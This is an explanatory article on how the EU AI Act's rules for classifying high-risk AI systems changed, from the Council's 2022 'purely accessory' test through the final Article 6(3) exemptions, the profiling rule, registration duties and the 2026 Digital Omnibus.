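# How the Council of the EU changed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems

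## How the AI Act decides that a system is high-risk

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It grades AI systems by risk, and the European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels. The highest level covers nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The second covers high-risk systems, which may go on the market only if they meet a long set of requirements. The other two levels are limited risk and minimal or no risk. High-risk systems carry the heaviest duties, so the rules for classifying them largely determine whom the law burdens.

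### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 contains the classification rules. One way for a system to be classed as high-risk is through the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, which cover goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The European Commission's *Article 6* gives the two conditions that together make an AI system high-risk under Article 6(1). The system must be a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks before sale that it meets the legal requirements. The AI in a surgical robot is a typical case.

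The other route, in Article 6(2), makes a system high-risk if Annex III lists its use. The annex has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. It names particular uses within each area, such as sorting CVs for a recruiter, scoring exams or rating a loan applicant's credit. The system's purpose matters much more than its technology, so the same language model can be part of a high-risk system when a company builds it into a CV-sorting tool and part of an ordinary one when the company uses it to draft advertisements. The Council's three changes all concern this route.

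Most of the duties that come with high-risk status fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, meet quality criteria for its training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. It must also run a quality management system, put the product through a conformity assessment, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Outside bodies are involved only for biometric systems, according to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Breaches of most of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or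 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the Act. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work (called the "user" in the drafts of 2021 and 2022), has fewer duties.

### The Commission's proposal and the governments' objections

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Article 6(2) of its draft was a single sentence under which systems with a listed use "shall also be considered high-risk", with no exceptions. A recruitment tool that only removed duplicate applications would have been high-risk, just like one that ranked the candidates, provided that both fell within the listed use and counted as AI. Article 7 let the Commission add uses to the list, within the eight areas, if they were at least as risky as those already there. The Commission could not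 remove a use unless the EU amended the law.

The automatic rule had the clear advantage that a provider could check the list to see whether its system was high-risk, without judging how dangerous the system was, and an authority could verify the answer in the same way. Many governments nevertheless thought that the rule covered far too many systems. Their comments are in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a working paper dated 18 November that collects the written views of 17 member states.

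Poland complained that even the simplest recruitment programs, or software that supports lawyers, could become high-risk for no apparent reason. It asked why telling people about vacancies, which are usually public, should count as high-risk. It also found the draft unclear, because recital 32, in the preamble, could support assessing each listed system separately, but the wording of Article 6(2) could not. The Netherlands feared that the broad definition of AI, the long list of techniques that counted as AI, and the broadly worded high-risk areas would together regulate algorithms with minimal risk to fundamental rights and overburden small firms. The Czech Republic expected almost all law-enforcement systems to qualify. Sweden warned against a rule that would make practically every activity with a modern IT component high-risk, and Belgium could not tell which in-house or small-scale tools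 the rules covered.

The governments agreed more on the complaint than on how to fix it. The Czech Republic wanted to exempt software that follows fixed rules set by humans, along with standard statistical methods such as regression. That exemption would have been easy to apply, but the technique a system uses is a poor guide to the harm it can do, because a loan decision made with a simple regression is just as final as one made with a neural network. Denmark wanted to limit the high-risk category to systems that pose a significant risk of serious harm, or of rights violations that would be hard to reverse. France proposed adding to Article 6(2) a requirement that a listed system also pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so classification would have required a judgement about each product instead of just a check against the list.

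The Czech Republic, Denmark and Sweden asked for a power to remove uses from the high-risk list. Denmark argued that the list could otherwise only grow.

Some governments worried that the law might cover too little. Slovakia found Article 6 mechanistic and worried that it would miss risks from wearable devices and voice assistants. Portugal and Spain thought the eight areas might prove too few, and wanted the Commission to be able to add uses outside them. These were opening positions, and some governments noted that they were still studying the text. Still, the Council had to deal with concerns that the list might leave out dangerous systems as well as complaints that it included harmless ones.

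### How the Council changed the text

The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states' governments, adopts most EU laws jointly with the directly elected European Parliament. Each examines the Commission's proposal separately. The Council's *Ordinary legislative procedure* explains that a working party of national experts in the Council goes through the technical detail before the file passes to Coreper, the committee of the member states' permanent representatives in Brussels. The file then goes to the ministers. The member state that holds the Presidency, which rotates every six months, chairs the work and redrafts the proposal, in versions called Presidency compromise texts, until enough governments can accept it.

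When the governments agree, ministers adopt a general approach, which is the Council's negotiating position. It normally serves as the first mandate for talks with the Parliament, but under the Council's rules Coreper can give the mandate instead if the Presidency judges that adopting a general approach would slow the law down. Negotiators from the Council and the Parliament then meet in trilogues, with the Commission as facilitator, and do most of the bargaining there. The EPRS (2025), the Parliament's research service, found that 86% of proposals in the 2019–2024 term passed at first reading, and it attributes the high share of such early agreements to trilogues. Wording in the Council's mandate therefore has a good chance of shaping the law, though it may change during the talks.

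For the AI Act, this took a little over a year and a half. The working party began discussing the Act in spring 2021, under Portugal's Presidency. Slovenia produced the first compromise text on 29 November 2021. It covered only Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes, but these included the classification rules. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), Slovenia rewrote all of Article 6. France redrafted the remaining articles and presented a consolidated text on 17 June 2022.

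The Czech Republic, one of the sharper critics in 2021, then took over the Council presidency. It held a debate on policy options on 5 July 2022 and circulated three more compromise texts by the autumn. The working party discussed the last one on 25 October and 8 November. On 18 November, Coreper agreed unanimously to send the final version to ministers without changes, according to its covering note, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Ministers adopted it as the general approach on 6 December 2022.

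The general approach changed the high-risk rules in three ways:

- A system with a listed use would no longer be high-risk if its output was "purely accessory", that is, of minor importance to the action or decision it fed into.
- The Council rewrote Annex III, deleting three uses, adding two and rewording others.
- The Commission would be able to remove uses from the list as well as add them.

The Council of the EU's press release that day, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), called the accessory test a "horizontal layer" on top of the list because it applied across all eight areas. The Council also narrowed the definition of AI to systems built with machine learning or with logic- and knowledge-based approaches. This partly addressed the Czech concern about simple software, but through a different part of the law.

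The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, and trilogue negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks. European Sources Online lists the formal steps that followed: the Parliament's vote on 13 March 2024, the Council's on 21 May, signature on 13 June and publication in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 12 July 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August.

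The numbering changed between versions. In the general approach of 2022, Article 6(3) contains both the rule that listed systems are high-risk and the exception for accessory output. In the final Act, the rule is in Article 6(2), and Article 6(3) contains only the exception, reworded. A comment on "Article 6(3)" from early 2023 may therefore be about the rule, the exception or both. Similarly, the product laws now in Annex I were in Annex II in 2021, when Annex I listed AI techniques.

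### Delegated acts, implementing acts and guidelines

The Commission can still change the high-risk rules or add detail to them without a new law. The power of the governments and the Parliament to stop it depends on which legal instrument it uses.

A delegated act changes the text of the law, but only its non-essential parts. The Commission needs one to amend Annex III or to change the conditions of the exemption in Article 6(3). The Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to the act, and either can extend that period by three months. An objection from either one stops the act, but neither can amend it. If neither objects, the act takes effect. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. That power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

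An implementing act sets uniform details for applying a law without changing its text. The AI Act uses the examination procedure for these measures. Under this procedure, a committee of member states can block the Commission's draft by qualified majority, but the Parliament has no veto.

This difference in control explains a 2021 dispute over how to update Annex III. The Council of the EU working paper shows that France, Spain, Sweden and the Netherlands wanted the Commission to do so by implementing act. France argued openly that, of the two legislators, only the Council should have a role. Estonia wanted the list fixed in the regulation itself, Finland wanted the Commission's powers narrowed or removed, and Denmark asked the Council's lawyers whether the list was a non-essential element. If it was not, a delegated act could not lawfully change it. The general approach kept delegated acts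 for the list but used implementing acts for general-purpose AI, where the Council of the EU noted that governments would "keep the final say".

Guidelines are the Commission's published explanation of how it interprets the law. Under Article 6(5), the Commission had until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines on classification, with examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. It had to consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states sit, but did not need the Board's consent, and neither the Parliament nor the Council can veto guidelines. A provider may well rely on guidelines more than on any other document, but they do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice's interpretation prevails if a case reaches it.

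### Where the law stands

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and has applied since 27 July. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May. That cannot be right, because the Official Journal dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June.

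The Omnibus left the wording of Annex III and the Article 6(3) exemption unchanged but narrowed the product route. AI that serves only convenience, performance optimisation or similar purposes no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a separate regime under its own sectoral law.

The larger change was to delay the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, and on 2 August 2028 for systems on the product route. The classification rules in Articles 6 and 7 start on the same dates, except for the duty to issue guidelines. EU legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards, which tell providers how to comply, were late and national authorities were being set up slowly. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025,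 and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the EPRS timeline.

A system put on the market before its start date under the high-risk rules is generally exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

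## The Council's "purely accessory" test

The exception for accessory output began as one of several options that the Czech government put to the other member states in the summer of 2022. The wording changed in every draft until November. On at least one reading of the text, a change from "if" to "unless" altered which systems would be high-risk.

### From significance to accessory output

The Council of the EU's *Presidency options paper for the policy orientation debate* (2022), which the Czech Republic wrote shortly before it took over the Presidency, repeated the complaint that Annex III might cover systems unlikely to do serious harm. It offered three options. Governments could leave the classification rule alone and rely on a shorter or more precise list. They could add general criteria for significant risk, against which each provider would assess its own system. Or they could classify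 listed systems by what they produced. A system that made the decision itself would always be high-risk, while one that only gave a human information would be high-risk if the information was significant for the decision.

The Czech presidency expected the output option to be easier for providers. It suggested starting from guidance on medical-device software, which raises a similar problem because much of this software informs a doctor's decision without making it. It also meant to apply the option only where Annex III did not already name the system's output. The general approach dropped that limit, so its exception covers the whole annex.

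After a debate on 5 July, the Presidency put the most popular options into its second compromise text. Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers* reported that classification would now take account of how significant an output was for a human's decision and of "the immediacy of the effect". Under the text's Article 6(3), a listed system would be high-risk if its output took effect immediately, without a human needing to validate it. It would also be high-risk if its output was the sole basis for a human's decision, or was "not purely accessory" to it, and might therefore lead to a significant risk.

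Italy supported the extra layer but called the new term "extremely vague". In its comments on the July draft, contained in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act*, Italy asked for a definition or examples. It also wanted the clause to refer to the role the information was "intended" to play, which would have tied classification more closely to the provider's stated purpose.

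The third text, in September, dropped immediate effect as a ground for classifying a system as high-risk. This probably made no difference for most automated systems, because an output that is itself the decision can hardly be accessory to it. But it could matter for a small automated step in a longer process. For example, an admissions program might sort applications by subject without human validation. The July text might have made that program high-risk. Under the September text it might not be, because the sorting may well be accessory to the decision on whom to admit.

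The Council's September draft therefore had a single test. A listed system was high-risk if its output was not purely accessory and might therefore lead to a significant risk. In the fourth text, dated 19 October, the Presidency replaced "if" with "unless". That draft's list of main changes mentions only edits to the paragraph on implementing acts, so the Presidency may have seen the switch as just a clarification. The switch required a new ending, because an exception for accessory outputs that "may therefore lead to" a significant risk would have exempted the wrong systems. The final text, from November, has an ending that works with "unless".

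### The adopted wording

Under Article 6(3) of the general approach, AI systems referred to in Annex III "shall be considered high-risk" unless their output is "purely accessory in respect of the relevant action or decision to be ..." and "is not therefore likely to lead to a significant risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights.

Under Recital 32, an output may be purely accessory if it has "only negligible or minor relevance for human action or decision". The Council of the EU gives translation for informative purposes and document management as examples. Profiling should not typically count as accessory, which leaves room for exceptions.

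The recital also describes output that is not purely accessory as having "a high degree of importance", which leaves a gap between minor relevance and high importance. An automated language score that counts for a fifth of an admissions decision, for example, would fall into this gap. The word "purely" in the article suggests that such a system would be high-risk, and a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. Still, a provider could have used the recital to argue that the system was not high-risk.

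The Council left it to the Commission to specify, through implementing acts, when a listed system's output would be purely accessory. The Commission would have had to adopt these acts within a year of the law's entry into force, which would have meant by 1 August 2025 if the final Act had kept the clause. The Parliament cannot veto implementing acts, so much of the boundary of the high-risk category would have depended on a measure that only national governments could block.

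### What "unless" changed

The September text and the general approach use the same two criteria, accessory output and significant risk, but combine them differently. Under the September text, a listed system was high-risk if its output was not purely accessory and also created a significant risk. Under the general approach, either condition is enough, so a listed system is high-risk unless its output is purely accessory and creates no significant risk.

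The table shows the result for each combination. It treats "may lead" in the September text and "likely to lead" in the general approach as the same level of risk. The last column gives the result if "therefore" makes risk depend entirely on whether the output is accessory.

| Output of a listed system | September text | General approach | Both texts, if "therefore" settles the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
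| Not accessory, significant risk | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Not accessory, no significant risk | Not high-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Purely accessory, significant risk | Not high-risk | High-risk | Not high-risk |
| Purely accessory, no significant risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |

If accessory output and low risk are separate conditions, systems that meet only one of them become high-risk. A program that assigns students to one of two equivalent courses would become high-risk because it decides which course each student takes, even though little depends on the result. A recruitment tool that removes duplicate applications would too. Removing duplicates is a minor step in choosing whom to hire, but if the tool mistakes two people with the same name for one, one of them loses the chance of a job.

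The word "therefore" may mean that whether an output is purely accessory and whether it creates risk are not separate questions. In the September text, it suggests that an output creates risk because it is not purely accessory, so the program that assigns students would be high-risk after all. In the general approach, it suggests that an output is low-risk because it is purely accessory, so the tool that removes duplicates would be exempt. On this reading, both texts make a listed system high-risk exactly when its output is not purely accessory, and the change to "unless" does not affect the result.

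This simpler reading has some support. The Council's covering note describes the test only in terms of whether the output is purely accessory, and the implementing acts were to define that term but not "significant risk". But this reading gives the words about risk almost no effect, and lawyers usually assume that each condition in a law has some effect. Recital 32 also complicates it, because the recital kept the September version's logic that a system should be high-risk "only when" its output is important enough to generate a significant risk. The simpler reading seems better, but a provider with a borderline product could not have been sure of it.

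The word "unless" also makes high-risk status the default when the facts are unclear, so a provider that wants to avoid the duties has to show that the exception applies. EU courts generally read exceptions narrowly.

### The argument for the exception

The Council's case for the test can be set out in five steps:

1. Annex III describes uses so broadly that it covers some systems unlikely to cause serious harm.
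2. The duties for high-risk systems should apply only where there is a significant risk.
3. In the listed uses, people come to harm through an action or decision, such as a refused visa or a dismissal.
4. An output that matters little to the action or decision therefore creates little risk.
5. Providers can recognise such outputs before they sell a system, once the Commission has explained the term.

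The Council of the EU makes the points about breadth and significant risk explicitly in its covering note. The rest is implicit in its choice of test.

Harm comes through decisions in much of Annex III, but not all of it. According to Recital 36 of the Council's general approach, systems that monitor workers' performance and behaviour may affect their rights to data protection and privacy. An employee under constant observation suffers that harm even if the manager never acts on the results. A test based only on an output's weight in a later decision could miss this harm.

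Whether an output of minor importance is low risk also depends on how people treat it. Article 14 of the Czech drafts required providers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. A provider that classed its recommendation tool as accessory would not have had to take this precaution, although the tool might be the kind that needed it.

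### Objections from governments and business

Estonia accepted that some limits on Annex III might be useful but had serious doubts about this one. Its comments of 4 October 2022, in the Council of the EU's *MEMBER STATE comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*, focus on decision-support tools, which suggest a decision or supply part of the basis for it. Estonia said that these tools had caused some of the worst cases for fundamental rights so far, and referred to an earlier comment for the evidence. It therefore insisted that the Act still cover them, and welcomed the removal of the July ground about outputs that needed no human validation.

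This is a good reason not to treat a human signature as proof of safety. It is a weaker objection to the test as written, because a recommendation that shapes a decision is not purely accessory to it. But it is difficult to settle who would make that judgement, and when. Estonia pointed out that whether an output is accessory depends on how customers use the system as well as how the provider designs it. A provider has to classify its product during development, often without knowing what its customers will do. Germany had already made the same point in the Council of the EU's *DE comments on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), dated 19 September, and proposed deleting the provision.

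Estonia also foresaw that a provider could easily get round the rule by stating in its contracts that customers may use the system only in an accessory way. The provider could then appear to escape its duties even if customers relied on the output. Germany's comments show why authorities would have struggled to stop this. Deployers had to use a system as its provider intended only if the system was high-risk, so a deployer that ignored such a clause might break its contract without breaking that rule of the Act. Providers also did not have to document why they had classed a system as not high-risk, so authorities would have had no reasoning to check.

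Estonia argued that the test would make supervision harder, because it is difficult to tell what is accessory when the AI is one part of a complex system. It said providers would interpret the term differently and compliance would suffer. It based this on four years of experience with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, whose unclear scope it believed had weakened both compliance and enforcement.

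Estonia would have preferred an explicit list of exempt uses, perhaps in a separate annex that the Commission could update, with a procedure for governments to seek changes. A list would have been much easier to apply but would still have left some hard cases, since a machine translation may be background reading in one asylum file and the main evidence in another.

Estonia also drafted a fallback in case the others kept "purely accessory". It used "unless" to make clear that the provision was a limited exception, and it reworded the paragraph on implementing acts. The fourth text, two weeks later, also switched to "unless", and the adopted sentence on implementing acts is almost word for word Estonia's. This does not prove that Estonia caused the change, because the Presidency also drew on other governments' comments and on bilateral talks, and someone else may have suggested the same wording.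 According to a note by the Council of the EU (2023), the ministers adopted the general approach unanimously, so Estonia and Germany did not block it.

BusinessEurope (2022), a European employers' federation, welcomed the Council's attempt to avoid blanket classification but said that the high-risk rules needed "more nuance". It thought that the categories were still too wide, that they overlapped with product-safety law, and that Annex III offered no clear method for identifying a high-risk system. It also objected to leaving such a crucial question to an implementing act, because companies would have to make investment decisions before they knew the answer. Estonia, by contrast, feared that too many systems would escape the high-risk category, but both asked for a rule that companies could apply with confidence.

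### A grammar checker and a benefits recommendation

Estonia's example of a harmless system was an AI tool that corrects the grammar of a university's acceptance letters. The correction has no influence on who gets in, so the tool would easily pass the accessory test. But as Estonia noted, it would fall outside Annex III even without any change to Article 6(3). The annex covers systems intended to determine access to education, which is not the purpose of a grammar checker.

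The example weakens the Council's argument a little, because a careful reading of the list would already have excluded some of the harmless software that worried governments. The exception matters only for systems that have a listed use but play a small part in it, and these are harder to judge than a spelling or grammar tool.

A system might read applications for a public benefit and recommend whether to grant or refuse each one, while a caseworker makes the final decision but nearly always follows the recommendation. Under the July draft, this system would not have been high-risk on the ground of immediate effect, because a human validates the result. It would have been high-risk on the other ground, because the recommendation is far more than accessory. It would also be high-risk under the general approach. If the system evaluates applicants' personal circumstances automatically, it also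 carries out profiling, which under recital 32 is a strong sign that the output is not accessory.

The provider could still reach a different answer before the sale. It might describe the recommendation as background information and point out that a caseworker always decides. It would not yet know how often caseworkers would agree with the system, and even that figure would be hard to interpret. Caseworkers who follow 97 of 100 recommendations may be deferring to the system or reaching the same conclusions on their own. To find out, an authority would need to compare these decisions with decisions caseworkers made without seeing the recommendation.

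The answer could also vary between offices. The provider's description might be fair in an office where caseworkers decide first and use the system only to catch oversights. But if caseworkers in another office have five minutes for each file, the recommendation may in practice be the decision. The provider sells both offices the same product and has to classify it before either uses it.

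## The exemptions in the final Article 6(3)

The final Act replaced the words "purely accessory" with a list of four kinds of task. A provider checks whether its system performs one of them, rather than judging how much the output matters to a decision in general. The rule came out of the Council's 2023 talks with the Parliament, which had its own way of keeping harmless systems out of the high-risk category.

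### The Parliament's "significant risk" test

Under the position the Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023, a system with a listed use was high-risk only if it also posed a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights or, for critical infrastructure, to the environment. A Council note of 25 September 2023 sets out this test next to the governments' version.

The Parliament wanted providers to weigh the severity, intensity, probability and duration of a harm together, and to consider whether it could affect one person, many people or a particular group. A severe but unlikely harm to one person could therefore count as significant, as could a mild harm likely to affect a whole group for years.

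A provider that thought its listed system fell below this threshold had to send the national supervisory authority a reasoned notification, which could be a single page. If the system was meant for two or more member states, the notification went to an EU-level AI Office. The authority then had three months to object. The provider could start selling as soon as it had sent the notification, but it faced a fine if it had misclassified the system and launched it within those three months. Authorities could still step in later if the system turned out to present a risk.

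In some cases, the Parliament's threshold was easier to escape than the Council's. For example, the program that assigns students to one of two equivalent courses may well pose no significant risk. But the Parliament's procedure was much stricter. Providers would have had to notify an authority of every exemption they claimed, whereas the Council's general approach did not even require them to write down their reasons. The Parliament's procedure would have given authorities a heavy workload, because they would have had to review each notification within three months.

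### The compromise of September 2023

Spain, which held the Council presidency at the time, proposed a rule that drew on both positions. Listed systems would be high-risk by default, as the Council wanted, unless they exceptionally posed no significant risk of harm, which was the Parliament's criterion. The provider would decide this itself. According to the Council of the EU, a system would pose no significant risk if it met at least one of three criteria:

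- It performed a narrow procedural task of low complexity, such as labelling files.
- It did not replace a human assessment, but confirmed or improved "an accessory factor" of one.
- It performed a preparatory task for an assessment.

The draft recital gave a reason for each criterion. Simple procedural tasks are so generic that using them in a sensitive area does not make them riskier. A system that improves part of a human assessment only adds a layer to it. When a system does a preparatory task, the steps that follow typically lower the risk. A system that profiled people would always count as high-risk, even if it met one of these criteria.

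Providers would document their assessment, hand it over on request and register the system in an EU database, instead of notifying authorities as the Parliament had proposed. Authorities could carry out random checks and order corrections. They would have far less work than under the Parliament's proposal, but nobody outside the company had to look at an exemption before the product went on sale.

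In the one remaining disagreement, the Parliament wanted to change the three criteria to give providers more freedom in classifying their systems, and the Presidency asked the governments whether they could accept that. The final text does give providers more freedom. It drops the words "of low complexity", and the criterion about an accessory factor now covers improvements to any completed human activity. It also includes a fourth condition, on detecting patterns in past decisions. The September text doesn't contain this condition, so the negotiators must have added it in the last months of the talks.

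### The rule in the final Act

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that does not pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies if the system is intended to do any one of the following:

- (a) perform a narrow procedural task;
- (b) improve the result of a previously completed human activity;
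- (c) detect decision-making patterns, or departures from earlier patterns, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- (d) perform a preparatory task for an assessment that is relevant to a listed use.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The Act uses EU data protection law's definition of profiling, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like a person's work performance, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour.

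According to Recital 53, a system does not materially influence the outcome of decision making if it has no impact on the substance of the decision, and thereby on its outcome, whether a human or a machine decides.

The natural reading is that a system needs to meet only one condition to be exempt. The September draft was clearer, because it treated any system that met a condition as posing no significant risk. In the final wording, the exemption "applies" where a system meets a condition, but it still covers only systems without significant risk. An authority could therefore argue that a plainly dangerous system stays high-risk even if its task is procedural.

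The four conditions also look like a complete list. The Commission has a separate power to add conditions, which it would hardly need if providers could rely on grounds of their own. Recital 53 is slightly less firm, since under its wording the absence of material influence "could include" the four situations.

### What remains of the Council's test

The final Article 6(3) keeps the Council's basic structure, in which a listed use makes a system high-risk unless an exception applies. It also keeps the Council's central idea that a system's influence on a decision matters. The new wording for that influence may come partly from the Parliament, whose version of Annex III covered systems that "materially influence" decisions on university admission. Recital 53 reuses the Council's two examples, translation and document management, as preparatory tasks.

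The final text dropped the open-ended judgement about importance. Under the 2022 text, a provider could have argued that a language score worth 1% of an admissions mark was of minor relevance and therefore purely accessory. Under the final rule, that score has some impact on the substance of the decision and is hard to fit into any of the four conditions for exemption. It probably also involves profiling, which would make the system high-risk even if it met one of those conditions.

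Under the final text, an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, whereas profiling had previously been only a strong indication of high risk. This change matters a great deal because many Annex III uses consist of evaluating people, such as their creditworthiness, exam answers or performance at work. For these uses, the exemption now covers mostly clerical tools.

Under the profiling rule, a system that recommends whether to grant a benefit is high-risk if it evaluates applicants' economic situation from their personal data, regardless of how often caseworkers follow its recommendations or how long they spend on each file. The provider can therefore tell whether the system is high-risk before the first sale.

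The final Act also dropped the Council's plan to define "purely accessory" in binding implementing acts. It provides for guidelines instead, an instrument that the Parliament had proposed for explaining significant risk.

### Recruitment software under the four conditions

Annex III covers systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A company might sell recruiters software with four functions, each as a separate system:

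| Function | Condition the provider might rely on | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Copies degrees and past jobs from CVs into database fields | (a) Narrow procedural task | Exempt |
| Polishes the language of a recruiter's interview notes | (b) Improving completed human work | Exempt |
| Flags decisions that depart from the recruiter's earlier ones | (c) Detecting decision patterns | Exempt if a human reviews the flags and the system does not profile anyone |
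| Ranks the candidates | (d) Preparatory task | High-risk, because ranking involves profiling |

Recital 53's examples of procedural tasks include converting unstructured data into structured data and detecting duplicates among a large number of applications. The tool that removes duplicate applications, whose status was doubtful under the general approach, therefore now has a good claim to be exempt. The recital's reason is that using such tasks in a sensitive area does not increase their risk, but sometimes it does. If the software fails to recognise foreign degrees and leaves the field empty, a recruiter who searches by degree will never see those applicants. An empty field in an archive of old invoices would matter much less.

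The exemption for CV sorting also depends on the software copying only what the CV contains. If it fills in a field for "leadership potential", it is evaluating the candidate.

Polishing notes is a simple case as long as the recruiter's opinion stays the same. Recital 53 mentions improvements to professional tone or academic style. Summarizing notes is a harder case, because software that shortens two pages to three lines might leave out the recruiter's one serious doubt. If the hiring manager then reads only the summary, the software has affected the substance of the decision.

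The check on past decisions is the most awkward of the four conditions. The recital's example is a tool that looks at a teacher's grading afterwards and flags possible inconsistencies. But a tool that tests whether a recruiter is consistent may be evaluating that recruiter's performance at work, which is part of the definition of profiling. It may also need to evaluate the candidates to tell which of them are alike. The legislators evidently thought that some such tools could qualify, or they would not have written the condition. A tool that compares rejection rates between departments, without assessing any individual, seems most likely to qualify.

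The condition also applies only when the software checks an assessment that a human has already completed. A provider cannot rely on it if the software predicts what the recruiter would decide and shows the prediction before the recruiter decides.

The profiling rule applies to ranking candidates by their expected performance, because this evaluates them using their personal data. A provider might call the ranking preparatory because the recruiter still chooses whom to interview, but the rule applies however closely recruiters follow the ranking. Translating CVs or indexing them for search would be much better examples of preparatory work.

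If the company sold all four functions as one system, the whole system would be high-risk, because the profiling rule has no exception for a system's harmless parts. Providers therefore have a reason to sell the ranking function separately.

### Documentation, registration and correction

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and give that documentation to national authorities if they ask (Article 6(4)). It must also register itself and the system in the EU database (Article 49(2)). Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a non-public section.

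Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, must evaluate an exempted system if it has sufficient reason to think that the system is high-risk. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the Act by a deadline. Under this procedure, the provider faces a fine only if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. This is more lenient than the Parliament's version, in which fines for misclassification did not depend on the provider's intention.

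The Digital Omnibus gave some of this work to the Commission's AI Office. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. If a model developer sells its own CV tool, for example, a national authority that suspects it is wrongly classified must ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work.

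The obvious criticism is that providers decide whether their own systems are exempt. They avoid the cost of the high-risk duties if they conclude that a system is exempt, and the people a mistake would harm take no part in the assessment. Providers now have to record their reasons, but they still make the initial decision.

In 2023 the Presidency answered that documentation and registration would make these decisions traceable, and that authorities could check them and order corrections. It would also be odd to require outside approval only for systems whose providers claim they are less risky, since providers of most high-risk Annex III systems carry out their own conformity assessment. The profiling rule also removes the provider's discretion in many of the cases where providers would be most tempted to claim an exemption.

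These are reasonable replies, but they depend on authorities having the staff and information to check. They also don't address providers that decide their product falls outside Annex III altogether. The duties to document and register apply only to a provider that accepts that its system has a listed use and then claims the exemption. A company with a borderline product may therefore prefer to argue that the list does not cover it, and the database will have no record of that decision.

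### The attempt to end registration

On 19 November 2025, in the proposal that became the Digital Omnibus, the Commission tried to abolish registration for exempted systems. It argued that registration was a disproportionate burden because these systems did not pose a significant risk. Providers would still have had to document their assessments.

The governments disagreed with the Commission. The Council Presidency's draft of 5 March 2026 crossed out the Commission's argument and described registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". It kept the duty to register but shortened the registration form. The Council adopted its negotiating mandate on 13 March, according to EPRS (2026). *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, an article from SCL, a society for technology lawyers, confirms that the mandate reinstated registration.

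As the March draft had proposed, the final Omnibus left Articles 6(4), 49(2) and 80 unchanged and deleted two items from the registration form: the short summary of why the system is not high-risk, and the list of member states where it is available. The provider must still give its contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the condition it relies on.

The Council thus preserved the register in a less useful form. A rejected job applicant may be able to find out that a provider says its CV tool performs a narrow procedural task, but not why. An authority in Portugal can no longer tell from the entry whether the tool is on sale there. Providers probably save little, because they still have to write the full assessment that they would have summarised.

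### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on classification. It published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation on 19 May, with separate chapters on the product route and Annex III.

The general principles affect the four conditions directly, because each depends on what a system is "intended" to do. According to the European Commission, the intended purpose follows from everything the provider publishes about the system, including its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. If these materials present a system as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. Ruling them out in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

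This partly addresses Estonia's worry that providers would escape their duties through a contract clause. The passage is about whether a system has a high-risk use, but the same reasoning should apply to the exemption. A company that advertises its software as a way to "find your best candidates first" would struggle to argue that the software only sorts CVs into fields.

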